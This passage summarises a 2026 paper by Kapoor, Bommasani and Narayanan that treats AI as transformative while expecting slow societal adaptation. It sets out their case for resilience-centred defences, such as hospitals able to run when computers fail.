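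In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from the view that one can take AI very seriously without believing the prophets. They place many AI chief executives among the technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to its effects on society. They regard advanced AI as transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, so that society will change more slowly than the software improves. Like Prévost, they think executives exaggerate the power of what they sell, but they differ from him in treating the technology's risks as real.

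They want a broad range of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, the most neglected part. Much of this would help whichever danger turned out to be the worst. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer from both criminals and runaway agents, and people can fund that protection without first agreeing on the odds of extinction. But the approach takes time, and institutions may not adapt fast enough if AI is already accelerating its own development as quickly as Amodei believes. Kapoor and colleagues include the prospects of such self-improvement among the questions on which society still needs evidence.
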